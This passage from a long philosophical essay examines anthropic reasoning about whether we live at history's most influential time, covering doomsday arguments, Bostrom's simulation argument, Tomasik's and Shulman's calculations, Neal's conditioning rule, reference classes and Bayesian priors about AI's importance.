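The higher prior does not make an influential place in a vast history more likely. In the example, nearly all of the 1 in 77,000 probability comes from the future in which we are the last generation. If we apply only self-sampling and then learn that we are among the million most influential people, the chance that a trillion trillion people will follow us falls from 90 per cent to about 1 in 14 trillion. *Doomsday rings twice* makes the same argument with different numbers.

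The possibility of a short future does not affect MacAskill's argument, because his hinge of history claim requires the future to be vast. If we are the last generation, the claim is false, however influential we are. Mogensen thinks this requirement changes Parfit's claim, and suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical. Someone can accept that and still think we may soon die out. But with that change, MacAskill's prior is no longer tiny.

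Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. MacAskill's low prior is the probability that we are among the most influential people if humanity goes on to fill the galaxy. Parfit described a situation in which we do not know whether humanity will survive, so MacAskill's prior is not the probability that we are among the most influential people still to live in that situation.

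### From today's risk to a short future

Shlegeris argued, without using birth ranks or random samples, that someone who agrees with MacAskill that our century is probably nothing special should expect a short future. He would start from today's extinction risk, because we know more about it than about how long humanity will last. If nuclear weapons alone create a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction this century, and the risk is the same in all other centuries, humanity will probably not last much longer than a thousand centuries. It would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting ten times as long.

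Shlegeris calculated that if every century carried the same risk, the 0.01 per cent chance of a trillion-year future in MacAskill's original essay would require that risk to be no higher than about one in a billion. To accept so low a figure, a person would have to be extraordinarily confident that nuclear war, pandemics and everything else were harmless. Shlegeris later noted that this objection does not apply to MacAskill's revised argument, which makes no assumption about how likely a long future is.

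MacAskill replied that his prior is also compatible with a high present risk that we can do little to reduce. In that case we would be less influential, but the future could still be long if the risk later fell.

A constant risk also limits how much anyone can gain by reducing it. Suppose every century has the same chance of being the last. Removing this century's risk entirely would then let humanity last exactly one century longer on average, whether the risk per century was 0.1 or 15 per cent, because later centuries would be as dangerous as before. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examined a range of more detailed models and found that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it.

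Shlegeris's inference is weak because it assumes that today's risk is typical, which he does not believe himself but assumed to show where it leads. Olum thinks that the probability distribution for humanity's lifespan has two peaks. We may destroy ourselves fairly soon, because we have the technology to do it but lack good safeguards. If we survive and settle the galaxy, we have a good chance of lasting a very long time. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 0.1 per cent per century for ever, and gives only a 1 per cent chance that it will fall to almost nothing within ten centuries, should still think that humanity has nearly a 1 per cent chance of lasting a million centuries.

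## The view that we are simulated

Even if humanity has a vast future, we may not be early in it, because the world we see may be a computer simulation run by a much later civilisation. That civilisation could create a great many people who, like us, seem to live in the early twenty-first century. If it did, we would have no reason to be surprised to find ourselves among them.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

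Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, does not claim outright that we live in a simulation. He argues that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost no civilisation at our level survives long enough to reach technological maturity.
- Almost no mature civilisation runs many ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of people like its own forebears.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

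Let *s* be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, *i* the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *k* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. For every real person who lives before maturity, there are then *s* × *i* × *k* simulated people on average, and the simulated share of all such people is:

*sik* / (*sik* + 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that one civilisation in 1,000 survives (*s*), one in 1,000 of the survivors is interested in running simulations (*i*), and each of those runs a billion (*k*). There would then be 1,000 simulated people for every real one, so 99.9 per cent of people would be simulated. If *k* is enormous, this share can be small only if *s* or *i* is close to zero.

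Bostrom expects *k* to be enormous because each simulation would need so little of the available computing power. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second using only known design principles. Simulating the mental life of everyone in human history would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, so the computer could run at least a million such histories every second. The program could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked through a microscope.

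At that speed, a single computer could make our position ordinary. In about four years, it could run 125 trillion copies of today's population of eight billion, matching the trillion trillion future people MacAskill imagines. This estimate uses Bostrom's figures, but he does not make it himself. With far fewer copies, we might still be more likely to be simulated than real, but it would remain surprising that we seem to be early.

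The last step infers the probability that we are simulated from the share of people who are. Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a genetic sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 60 per cent of people carry the sequence and you have not been tested, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it, however different you are from everyone else. The doomsday argument needs a much stronger principle, because it treats us as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, even though we know roughly when we live. In Bostrom's argument, we are a random sample only of people who cannot tell whether they are simulated.

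### What the argument assumes

If simulated people had no experiences, we could not be among them. Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, that a computer would be conscious if it copied the structure of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to the individual synapse. He says this assumption is quite widely accepted. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can reject the view that we are simulated.

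Civilisations must also run such simulations in large numbers. Bostrom points out that for almost none to do so, most would have to decide that simulating people who suffer is wrong and also stop every individual who had the means and the wish to do it. That is less demanding if the lock-in view is right, since a civilisation with one permanent set of values might contain no dissenters. But different civilisations could lock in different values, and a few that ran many simulations could produce most of the people who seem to live in our position.

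A third difficulty is that our evidence about computers comes from the world we see. If that world is a simulation, we may be unable to learn anything from its physics about the machine that runs it. Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that if we live in a simulation, the third of his three claims is true, and that if we don't, our evidence about physics is sound and the original argument shows that one of the three is probably true. The reply works for the three-part conclusion, but it leaves open what the simulators are like. They may not be descendants of people like us, and they may have no interest in history.

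*Simulation expectation* (Thomas 2021) argues that we are probably simulated, but that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, would not necessarily make this more likely. Bostrom's FAQ suggests one reason why it might not. Simulators with limited resources might stop the people inside from running their own simulations, in which case most simulated civilisations would never run any. A civilisation that ran many would then have some evidence that it was not simulated.

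Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites one of Bostrom's earlier works for a figure of around 20 per cent. Bostrom also notes that many people find it obvious which of the three claims is true, but disagree about which one.

### Simulations of pivotal periods

Bostrom's argument covers everyone who lives before technological maturity, including medieval farmers. MacAskill's version, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, applies specifically to people who seem to live at the decisive moment. Historians today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and he expects our descendants to be similarly interested in whichever period determined their history. If they simulate that period more than any other, seeming to live in it is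 evidence of being simulated.

Suppose simulators run 1,000 simulations of the pivotal century and one of an ordinary century. Someone who seems to live in the ordinary century has an even chance of being simulated, while someone who seems to live in the pivotal one has a 99.9 per cent chance. This difference depends on simulators choosing particular periods. If they ran only complete histories, from the first humans to technological maturity, every century would have the same number of copies, and seeming to live in a pivotal one would not be extra evidence of being simulated. Complete histories could still explain why we seem to be early, because they would all stop before the long future began.

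MacAskill thinks that simulated people have much weaker reasons to work on AI safety or extinction risk. Their future is probably short, and prolonging it may not add to the total amount of experience, because the simulators would otherwise use the computer for another simulation. They are also probably unaware of some important fact about how they should act. He concludes that noticing how pivotal our time seems should not make us much more confident that we live at a pivotal time and are not in a simulation, which is the claim that matters most for action.

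However, he does not think we should become much more confident that we are simulated. He sees the simulation as just one version of the suspicion that "something funny" is going on, and he prefers the more banal explanation that some of the arguments for our importance are weak.

Whether that preference is right depends on how likely each explanation was beforehand. Suppose you initially gave a 10 per cent chance to being misled by weak arguments and a 1 per cent chance to being simulated, and that either would make our time seem pivotal. Seeing that it does seem pivotal leaves the odds at 10 to 1 in favour of being misled. With the 20 per cent figure for simulation, the odds would be 2 to 1 in favour of being simulated. MacAskill's preference is reasonable because we know from long experience that people reason badly about the future, whereas nobody has yet observed a simulation with conscious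 people in it. But someone who has examined the arguments about AI and found them strong has little reason to think they were misled by weak ones. The arguments could be strong even if we are simulated, because people in an accurate simulation of a pivotal period would have arguments as good as those of the people they were copied from.

For this reason, the hypothesis also does not support the claim that early people lack influence. As Shlegeris pointed out, it lowers our confidence that we are early, but it is almost no evidence against the influence of people who really are early. In Tallinn's story, the original Fred would still be responsible for the fate of the universe, even though the simulated Freds may be in charge of nothing.

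### Tomasik's calculation

If most of the people who seem to be in our position are simulated, they may do more good by helping those around them than by trying to shape a distant future that never comes. Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with future suffering, tried to work out how much difference this makes. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, compares the value of acting for the distant future, *L*, with the value of acting for the short term, *S*. He measures experience in units equal to one year of a typical human life and uses these quantities:

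| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | Experience on Earth over the next century or two | No separate estimate |
| *N* | Experience that an average civilisation on the verge of settling space will go on to create | At least 10^30 times *E* |
| *T* | How much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control | 10^4 |
| *D* | Discount for the difficulty of affecting the distant future | 10^-3 |
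| *F* | Share of *N* devoted to detailed simulations of planets on the verge of settling space | 10^-6 |

For every real planet at our stage, which contains *E* units of experience, there are simulated planets containing *F* × *N* units. The real share is therefore *E*/(*E* + *FN*). Tomasik assumes that simulations of our period end fairly soon, so that acting for the distant future achieves something only on a real planet, where it is worth *N* × *T* × *D*. Acting for the short term is worth *E* in both cases. Dividing one by the other gives:

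*L*/*S* = *E*/(*E* + *FN*) × *NTD*/*E* = *TD*/(*E*/*N* + *F*)

*E*/*N* is so small that we can ignore it unless *F* is also tiny. With Tomasik's estimates, the result is 10^4 × 10^-3 / 10^-6, or 10^7, so acting for the distant future is still ten million times better. If there were no simulations, *F* would be zero and the same estimates would give at least 10^31. The possibility of simulations lowers the result by at least 24 orders of magnitude.

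His estimates are rough, and he sets them above his medians because rare extreme cases can dominate an average. He gets *D* by multiplying two discounts. The first is about 0.1, because he might be 75 per cent sure of helping rather than harming in the short run but only 53 per cent sure in the long run. The second is 0.01, because later generations or AI systems may undo what we do. For *T*, he supposes that 0.01 per cent of future experience is 100 million times as intense as ours. For *F*, he supposes that 0.01 per cent of future experience belongs to ancestor-simulations of some kind and that 1 per cent of those simulate the period just before a civilisation settles space.

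Tomasik says that other inputs could make short-term help the better choice. That would require a smaller *T* × *D*, because *F* is a share and can't exceed 1, and even at 1 his values for *T* and *D* favor helping the distant future by about ten to one. For example, if future experience matters no more per unit than ours, *T* is 1, and short-term help is better once *F* exceeds 1 in 1,000.

The calculation leaves out small simulations. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines a simulated party at the turn of the millennium that lasts one night and includes only the guests and a few people visible from the building. A guest who sent money to another continent would help nobody, because nobody there would be simulated. Short-term help counts in Tomasik's formula only if the simulation lasts at least a few decades and includes most of the people and animals on Earth.

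If simulations instead continued for billions of years, the people in them would also have distant futures to protect. Tomasik doubts that many simulations last that long, because a civilisation can run a great many short simulations with the resources needed for one long one, and simulating a planet-sized computer would probably take a computer at least as large. Short-lived companies and computer processes also far outnumber long-lived ones.

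### Choosing for one person or for every copy

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Carl Shulman objected that simulating people at a pivotal time doesn't reduce the influence of the real ones. The first two rows of the table give his example. The third row, which is not his, is the first divided by the second.

| | A person at a pivotal time | A person at an ordinary time |
|---|---|---|
| Future people whom the real person influences | 10^60 | 10^55 |
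| Simulated copies of that person | 10^50 | 10^42 |
| Average influence of everyone who seems to be that person | 10^10 | 10^13 |

The total favours the pivotal time by a factor of 100,000, while the average favours the ordinary time by a factor of 1,000. The average matters for how much one individual can expect to achieve, and the total matters for what everyone in the same apparent position should do, given that they will all reason alike.

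These approaches can lead to different choices when you don't know whether your time is pivotal. MacAskill replied to Shulman that the most pivotal time might be simulated 1,000 times as often as the twentieth most pivotal without being 1,000 times as influential. If so, you should give more weight than before to the possibility that you live at the less pivotal time.

Another reader answered with a simpler case. Suppose your time is equally likely to be pivotal, with one real version of you and 1,000 simulated ones, or less pivotal, with only the real one. To complete the example, suppose the real person can do 10 units of good by preparing for a pivotal time if the time is pivotal, or 1 unit by preparing for an ordinary time if it is ordinary. On the self-sampling assumption, you have only a 1 in 2,002 chance of being the real person at a pivotal time, so preparing for one is worth about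 0.005 units, against 0.5 for preparing for an ordinary time. But if someone had to write a single instruction in advance for every version of you, "prepare for a pivotal time" would be worth 5 units, and "prepare for an ordinary time" would still be worth 0.5.

If everyone follows the individual calculation, then by their own standards the expected result is a tenth as good as it could be. An altruist who doesn't mind which copy does the good therefore has a strong reason to use the total. The reader pointed out that the self-indication assumption gives the same answer even to someone who counts only the effects of their own actions. The assumption makes a world with 1,001 versions of you 1,001 times as likely, which exactly offsets your smaller chance of being the real one.

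The same choice determines whether Tomasik's argument works for someone who doubts that simulations exist. If you are 99 per cent sure that there are none and think of yourself as one individual, you are almost certainly real, and the distant future keeps nearly all of its 10^31 advantage. If you choose for all your copies, you also have to count the 1 per cent chance that there are 10^24 of them, each helping the people nearby, which reduces the advantage to about 10^9. Choosing for every copy therefore strengthens both the case for acting as if our time is pivotal and the case for short-term help.

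Bostrom argues that if most people in our apparent position were simulated, and all of them bet that they were, most would win. That is a good reason to believe that we are simulated, but not to act as if we are, because the few who are not simulated could do more harm by neglecting the distant future than all the others could do good. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar as saying that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon, even though most people who think so are in mental institutions, because your actions matter a lot if you are right.

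Shulman granted that things might be different if most of the value in history lay in simulations. His figures come close to this case if they describe a whole generation instead of one person. Simulating ten billion people 10^50 times would create 10^60 lives, as many as the generation influences in the real future.

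## The view that there is nothing left to explain

If humanity has a long history, somebody has to live near the start of it, and if some people have more influence than others, somebody has to have the most. So perhaps we need no special explanation for being those people, just as a lottery needs none for having a winner.

"Someone has to be first" explains why someone is in that position, but it gives no particular person a reason to believe that they are. Someone has to win the lottery too, but that isn't evidence that a particular ticket has won. The reply is a good answer for people who already know that they live early and wonder how it happened, but it doesn't help those who doubt that they live early or that living early gives them any influence.

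This view does weaken one argument from absurdity. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* reports deBoer's view that it would be absurd for the world to end tomorrow and for you, out of everyone in history, to have predicted it correctly. But if an apocalypse ever happens, people will be alive the day before, and those who expect it will be right. A rule against ever believing such a thing would certainly mislead them. MacAskill could reply that the same rule would be right for everybody else, and that we don't know in advance which group we belong to. To find out, we need evidence that people living at ordinary times would be unlikely to have.

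### Checking the ticket

MacAskill compares a prior of 1 in 100 million to the chance of winning the lottery, and lottery winners overcome those odds by checking their tickets. Suppose the winning number has eight digits, people have bought all 100 million possible tickets, and they misread a wrong digit as the right one once in a thousand times. Most losing tickets have several wrong digits, so their owners would have to make several mistakes at once to think they had won. Only 72 tickets have a single wrong digit, so on average about 0.07 losers would think they had won, compared with one real winner. A person whose ticket seems to match should therefore be about 93 per cent sure of having won, and more than 99.99 per cent sure if a second, independent check gives the same result.

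The first look has a Bayes factor of more than a billion because losers hardly ever see a winning number. That is far above the roughly 11 million that MacAskill's argument requires if a hundred trillion people are still to come. An email announcing a win is much weaker evidence, and it is fishy in the way MacAskill warns about. If fraudsters send 10,000 such emails for every genuine one, the recipient has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having won, however convincing the message looks.

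Our evidence that we live early is like the matching number. People in the middle of a vast history would not find records of only about 100 billion births and a galaxy with no sign of anyone else, unless they were in a simulation. The arguments that we are influential may be more like the email, because people in ordinary centuries can also find persuasive reasons to think their own time is decisive. The lottery example therefore shows that evidence can easily overcome a tiny prior, but not that our evidence of influence has done so.

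In the debate between MacAskill and Shlegeris, one commenter imagined Alice, who will receive $100 million if her lottery ticket wins. She compares her numbers with the winning ones on her phone, and seven match before the battery dies and she can check the rest. While she looks for a charger, she considers giving the money to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied threats to humanity's survival. It then occurs to her that the chance that a given person wins and that such a gift would also reduce existential risk is extremely small. She wonders whether the arguments for the gift are strong enough to overcome those odds.

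The odds against winning a lottery are a reason to doubt that a ticket holder has won, though seven matching digits have already overcome most of them. They are no reason to doubt that giving the money to charity would do good. Suppose she has one digit left to check and thinks the gift has a 50 per cent chance of helping. The chance that she wins and the gift helps is then 5 per cent. If the last digit matches, it rises to 50 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the charity.

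The hinge of history claim similarly combines the idea that we live early in a vast history with the idea that early people have the power to shape it. Most of the improbability comes from the first idea, so it should not count against the arguments for the second. The comparison is imperfect, because a gift's usefulness does not depend on how other ticket holders fare, whereas MacAskill's claim ranks us against everyone else. Even among early people, only some can rank at the top, but we are then competing with billions of people rather than trillions of trillions.

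### Why we are not bacteria

Bacteria have so far outnumbered humans on Earth by more than 10^24 to one, and the observable universe contains far more neutrinos than that. If we treat ourselves as drawn at random from all of them, it is extremely improbable that we are human. Carl Shulman used these examples in reply to MacAskill's remark that being early is much stronger evidence than the familiar arguments about AI. Shulman argued that however broad a class we choose, our knowledge of our actual situation cancels the improbability. We can understand AI without thinking about neutrinos, and he thought it more confusing than helpful to say that our being humans rather than neutrinos contributes 10^70 times as much to the case for worrying about AI as any analysis of AI does.

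*The Meta-Anthropic Argument* similarly argues that we get strange results, such as the doomsday argument, when we reason only from the fact that we are intelligent and leave out another fact about ourselves that is unusual.

Shulman applied the point to the size of the future population. Suppose people eventually build Dyson spheres, structures that capture most of a star's energy, and that these will house either a certain number of people or twice as many. All of them would know which era they live in, so the number of people in our circumstances is the same either way. Doubling the future population should therefore not change how likely we think a lock-in is this century. The size of the future population also cancels out in Lukas's calculation of how likely early people are to be influential.

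The cancellation doesn't apply to simulated people, because a simulation adds to the number of people who seem to be in our position. Shulman also conceded that a vast future gives later people more chances to influence a lock-in that might matter even more than anything this century. He thought such a lock-in became rapidly less likely as civilisation aged and spread. The size of the future can therefore affect how our influence compares with that of later people, even if it doesn't affect how much we can do.

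His examples are easier than the case he applies them to. I can see that I am not a bacterium, and historians can estimate how many people came before me, but nobody can see how much influence they have over the next billion years. Once the improbability of being early has been cancelled, we still have to work out what people in our situation can achieve, and we may be bad at it. MacAskill can still suspect that we are reasoning poorly, but a prior of one in a million trillion no longer supports that suspicion.

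Shulman also assumes that we should consider the number of people in our circumstances rather than their share of all people. Anyone who accepts self-sampling alone will disagree, because a larger future makes people like us a smaller share of the total. Whether anything is left to explain therefore depends partly on whether we should treat ourselves as a random sample.

### The case against random sampling

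The physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, argue that we should not assume we are typical of intelligent beings. They imagine two theories about life in the solar system. In the first, intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber us because their planet is so much larger. In the second, Jupiter is empty. They say it would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it makes humans untypical.

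Self-sampling leads to that conclusion. If there are *H* humans and *J* jovians, it multiplies the probability of our evidence by *H*/(*H* + *J*), the chance that a randomly chosen intelligent being is human. With 1,000 jovians for every human, this favours an empty Jupiter by about 1,000 to 1. Hartle and Srednicki say the factor would be right if someone had picked one being at random from the solar system and found it to be human, but nobody has done this. They add that squaring the factor because both of them are human would raise the odds to about a million to one, and would clearly be wrong.

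They call this mistake the selection fallacy. In their view, we should ask only how likely each theory makes the data we have. We have counted the humans and have not observed any jovians, so a theory's prediction about the number of jovians makes no difference. The same goes for people who do not exist yet. A theory that trillions of people will follow us can predict our data as well as a theory that few will.

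They allow people to favour theories that make us typical, but want them to say openly that this is a prior and not a result of the evidence. As a warning, they mention the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who reasoned in 1698 that since the Earth was just one planet among others, the other planets probably had inhabitants and some liquid that served as water.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) shows that Gott's version of the doomsday argument still yields a prediction, though a different one, even if we assume that we are untypical. To avoid any prediction, we must refuse to assign probabilities to our place in the order of births, as Hartle and Srednicki in effect do.

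This view has a serious drawback if the universe is very large. Hartle and Srednicki describe a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only, say, one in 1,000 is. You observe red. If observers are so rare that there is probably at most one in all of time, your observation favours the all-red theory by 1,000 to 1. But if there are enough cycles for someone to observe red on either theory, Hartle and Srednicki conclude that your observation favours neither, even though nearly all observers see blue on the second theory.

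*Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) objects that Hartle and Srednicki's method would put an end to experimental science. In a large enough universe, every possible result will occur by chance in some laboratory, so no result could rule out any theory. Even building a second laboratory would make the experiments in both less conclusive. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, traces the problem to the probabilities. For a given theory, the probabilities of all the possible observations should add up to one. If a universe is certain to contain some people who see red and some who see blue, Hartle and Srednicki's method gives each observation a probability of one, so the total is two. Page agrees with them, however, that a theory is not wrong merely because it makes us untypical.

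*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) claims that anyone can test whether they are typical in a few minutes, by listing some personal data and comparing each item with the world's population. This may show that they are fairly typical of people alive today, but it can't show that they are typical of people who have not been born. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) defends the more modest view that scientists have to assume their measurements are typical of whatever they are studying. They also look for bias in the sample and may find that the assumption was false. Nobody can yet make that check for the whole of human history.

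The prediction seems to fail in one case where we can compare it with what we see. Olum's *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* considers an infinite universe in which some civilisations spread across their galaxies. Suppose only one in a million does so, but each of these has a billion times as many members as an ordinary civilisation. Large civilisations then contain about 1,000 times as many people as all the small ones, so a randomly chosen observer should expect to live in a large one, but we do not. Olum infers that there is an important flaw either in our picture of the universe or in this way of reasoning. Hartle and Srednicki think the flaw is in the reasoning.

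### Conditioning on everything we know

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Neal (2006) tries to do without random sampling and still let us learn from experiments. His rule is to take into account everything you know, including all your memories, but only as the fact that someone with those memories exists, not that you are that person. Philosophers call information about who or where one is indexical.

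Neal illustrates the rule with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. You are one of them, and you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. Your tosses have no bearing on how many other subjects there are, but if you take into account only the fact that some subject got this sequence, you will wrongly think 20 subjects about seven times as likely as one. If you also include everything else you remember, each subject has the same tiny chance of matching the whole description, so the chance that one of them does is 20 times as high with 20 subjects as with one. You were also 20 times as likely to be recruited for the larger experiment.

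Your memories include your approximate birth rank. The chance that someone exists with all your memories does not depend on how many people are born later, as long as enough people are born for someone to have that rank. Considering your place in history therefore does not make a vast future less probable. Neal's rule thus gives a formal basis for Shulman's cancellation, at least for worlds that differ only in their later population.

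Bostrom thinks we need some sampling rule because of "freak observers." In a big enough universe, every possible observation is made by someone, including every misleading one. So if all I know is that someone has observed a certain result, I have learned nothing about the world. If I can treat myself as a random observer, and most observers are not misled, I can trust what I see.

Neal accepts that misleading observations are common in the universe. Any measurement has at least a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and more than a billion planets may have intelligent inhabitants. But hardly any of these mistaken observers will share all your other memories. Someone with your exact memories, including your memory of the result, is far more likely to exist if the result is correct. This reasoning holds unless the universe is so large that it contains near-copies of you who got different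 results. Neal estimates that such a universe would have to be larger than the part we can observe by a factor of roughly 1 followed by 30 billion zeros.

An infinite universe would be large enough, and many cosmologists take that possibility seriously. Neal replies that if everything happens somewhere, our ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics run into problems too, so we should be wary of testing rules against such cases. This warning is fair, but Neal still has no answer to Bostrom for the kind of universe that prompted the problem.

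The rule also favours theories with many observers, as the presumptuous philosopher does. Brewer and colleagues imagine a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell and knows nothing of astronomy. She does not know, even to within many orders of magnitude, how often life arises on suitable planets. By Neal's rule, she can conclude from her own existence, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that it arises on more than one in 1,000 of them. Neal argues that favouring the theory with more observers may be justified when two theories describe a universe of the same size and differ only in how densely observers fill it. When the theories differ about its size, he thinks we can draw no clear conclusion.

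### Choosing the reference class

People who keep the self-sampling assumption can try to remove the surprise by choosing a narrow reference class. If the class contains only people who know they live in the early twenty-first century, it excludes the trillions who may live later, and our being early is not a coincidence. Neal objects that nothing about the world determines which class to use. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a prior, but Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything.

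He gives three examples of what can follow. If our descendants settle the galaxy only after they have put computers in their brains, and we decide that such people are not human, the doomsday argument no longer counts against their settling it. If archaeologists discovered that 100 billion more people than we thought had lived in ancient China, our birth ranks would rise, and in one of his calculations the odds of settling the galaxy would double. Suppose you live among 100 people in the highest village in the world, and can't tell whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. Self-sampling shifts the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the smaller figure, just because you live so high up.

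Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, objects to narrow classes. If the date at which a person lives is enough to separate them from everyone else, he argues, we could equally put each conscious thought in a class by itself. We could then infer nothing from sampling. He favours the widest possible class, which includes all forms of consciousness.

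Neal also argues against narrow reference classes by imagining two friends of different kinds who share all their information but still disagree, because each counts only their own kind. Suppose there are ten humans and either ten or 1,000 intelligent machines, with both numbers equally likely at first. Each human has one machine as a companion. A human would have a companion in either case, so having one doesn't change the human's odds. A machine would be certain to have a human companion if there were ten machines, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance if there were 1,000. A machine that has a human companion and counts only machines should therefore favour the smaller number by 100 to 1.

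| Rule | The human's odds of 1,000 machines against ten | The machine's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, each counting only its own kind | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Self-sampling, both counting both kinds | About 1 to 50 | About 1 to 50 |
| Neal's rule | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The companions agree if they use a class that includes them both, but then someone who uses self-sampling must know everyone they ought to be able to agree with before choosing a class. Brewer and colleagues, who keep a sampling step, instead require the class to include at least everyone the question is about. For example, Alice can't work out what share of British people are Welsh by treating herself as a random person from Wales. MacAskill's claim is about everyone who will ever live, so by this standard the class must include them all, and anyone who uses a narrower class is avoiding his question.

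### If most future minds are artificial

The choice of reference class could matter a great deal if machines come to outnumber people. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilisations often build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer in a large universe may be more likely to be artificial than biological. As far as we can tell, we are not artificial. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, takes this as evidence that superintelligent AI is less likely to come, because if it were going to spread, our own minds would be improbably small compared with most of the minds that ever exist.

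Pereira gives larger minds more weight in the sample, because otherwise we should expect to be one of the animals that greatly outnumber us. *Ants are not Conscious* (Standish 2008) discusses a similar argument, in which a naive reasoner concludes that ants are not conscious because they far outnumber humans and we should otherwise expect to be ants. Pereira's weights can make humans typical among animals without assuming that animals lack consciousness, but they also make us less typical of a future full of superintelligent machines.

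Even if we accept the reasoning, we can't infer from it what will happen to AI. If 1,000 conscious machines will exist for every human who ever lives, and each mind counts equally, the chance of being human is 1 in 1,001. Our being human therefore favours a future without conscious machines over this one by about 1,000 to 1. There might be no conscious machines because nobody builds advanced AI, humanity dies out first, or machines fill the galaxy without being conscious. Someone already confident that advanced AI is coming could take the argument as evidence that it will not be conscious.

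Self-indication and Neal's rule both cancel this evidence, because the number of humans with memories like ours is the same whether or not the machines come later. Brewer and colleagues think some of it remains but is weak. By their method, a person who starts by thinking that every possible human share of the conscious population is equally likely should raise the chance that humans are the majority from 50 to 75 per cent. The evidence looks much stronger in the example above only because that example allows just two possible shares, all or 1 in 1,001. Brewer and colleagues also note that the hypothesis that best fits this evidence is that you are the only conscious being, so we should conclude little from the best fit alone.

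If the reference class contains only conscious observers and future machines are not conscious, the machines do not belong in it. Even if a trillion trillion machines came after us, there might then be few conscious beings other than humans. We would have an ordinary place among conscious beings even if our decisions determined what happened to the whole galaxy. Whether our position is improbable would depend on whether the machines are conscious, which has no bearing on how much we can affect them.

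Whether AI is conscious is also very hard to establish. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that we should judge the question only on scientific evidence, and that this evidence supports only agnosticism. Brewer and colleagues avoid the problem by separating reference classes from consciousness. They point out that we can learn about rocks in general from one rock, and reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs, ants or large language models are conscious. *Anthropocentric Bias* shows that the same reasoning works for coloured balls. On this view, whether machines belong in the class depends on what we are trying to find out, so we still have to decide whether a human is a fair sample of a population that includes them.

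In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober start from the same idea that we are probably not special, but use it to argue for more consciousness in the universe. They argue that if aliens behaved as intelligently as we do but had no experiences, we would be implausibly lucky to be conscious, so we should assume that such aliens are conscious too. They do not extend this assumption to machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness.

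Their argument compares us with everything that behaves intelligently, and it would be surprising if we were among the few members of that group that are conscious. Pereira compares us only with conscious beings, so the surprise would be finding ourselves among the few that are not machines. The idea that we are not special can therefore count for or against a universe full of other conscious minds, depending on the comparison group.

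## How far evidence about AI can raise a very low prior

Someone who starts with a very low prior that we live near the pivotal period of AI development could still come to believe it if the evidence about AI were strong enough. In 2022 MacAskill thought it was not. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million, and he thought informal arguments without data behind them could not provide that. Researchers have since collected a lot of data on AI. How much the data raise the probability depends on the prior and on what the data are evidence for.

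### Where the prior decides the answer

The table shows the probability after updating each of three priors on evidence of three strengths. The factor of 3 comes from MacAskill's medical trial, 100 is the factor for "decisive" evidence, and 10,000 is the factor he required in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* to raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The prior of 1 in 40 is roughly the Jeffreys prior if we count lives instead of centuries.

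| Prior | Bayes factor of 3 | Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 40 | 7 per cent | 72 per cent | 99.6 per cent |

Someone who starts with a prior of 1 in 100 million remains a sceptic in every column, while someone who starts at 1 in 40 should take the claim seriously after evidence no stronger than that from one medical trial. Suppose both agree that the evidence about AI has a Bayes factor of 100, which is also the most that MacAskill's false-alarm estimate allows. The first then ends up at one in a million and the second at 72 per cent. They could argue about AI for years without getting any closer, because their disagreement is about their priors.

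The rows describe slightly different claims, however. The prior of 1 in 40 is for a decisive event in our time, while the other two are for our century, or the people in it, ranking at the top in influence. Someone who accepts the bottom row still has to show that people alive now could affect the event.

### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

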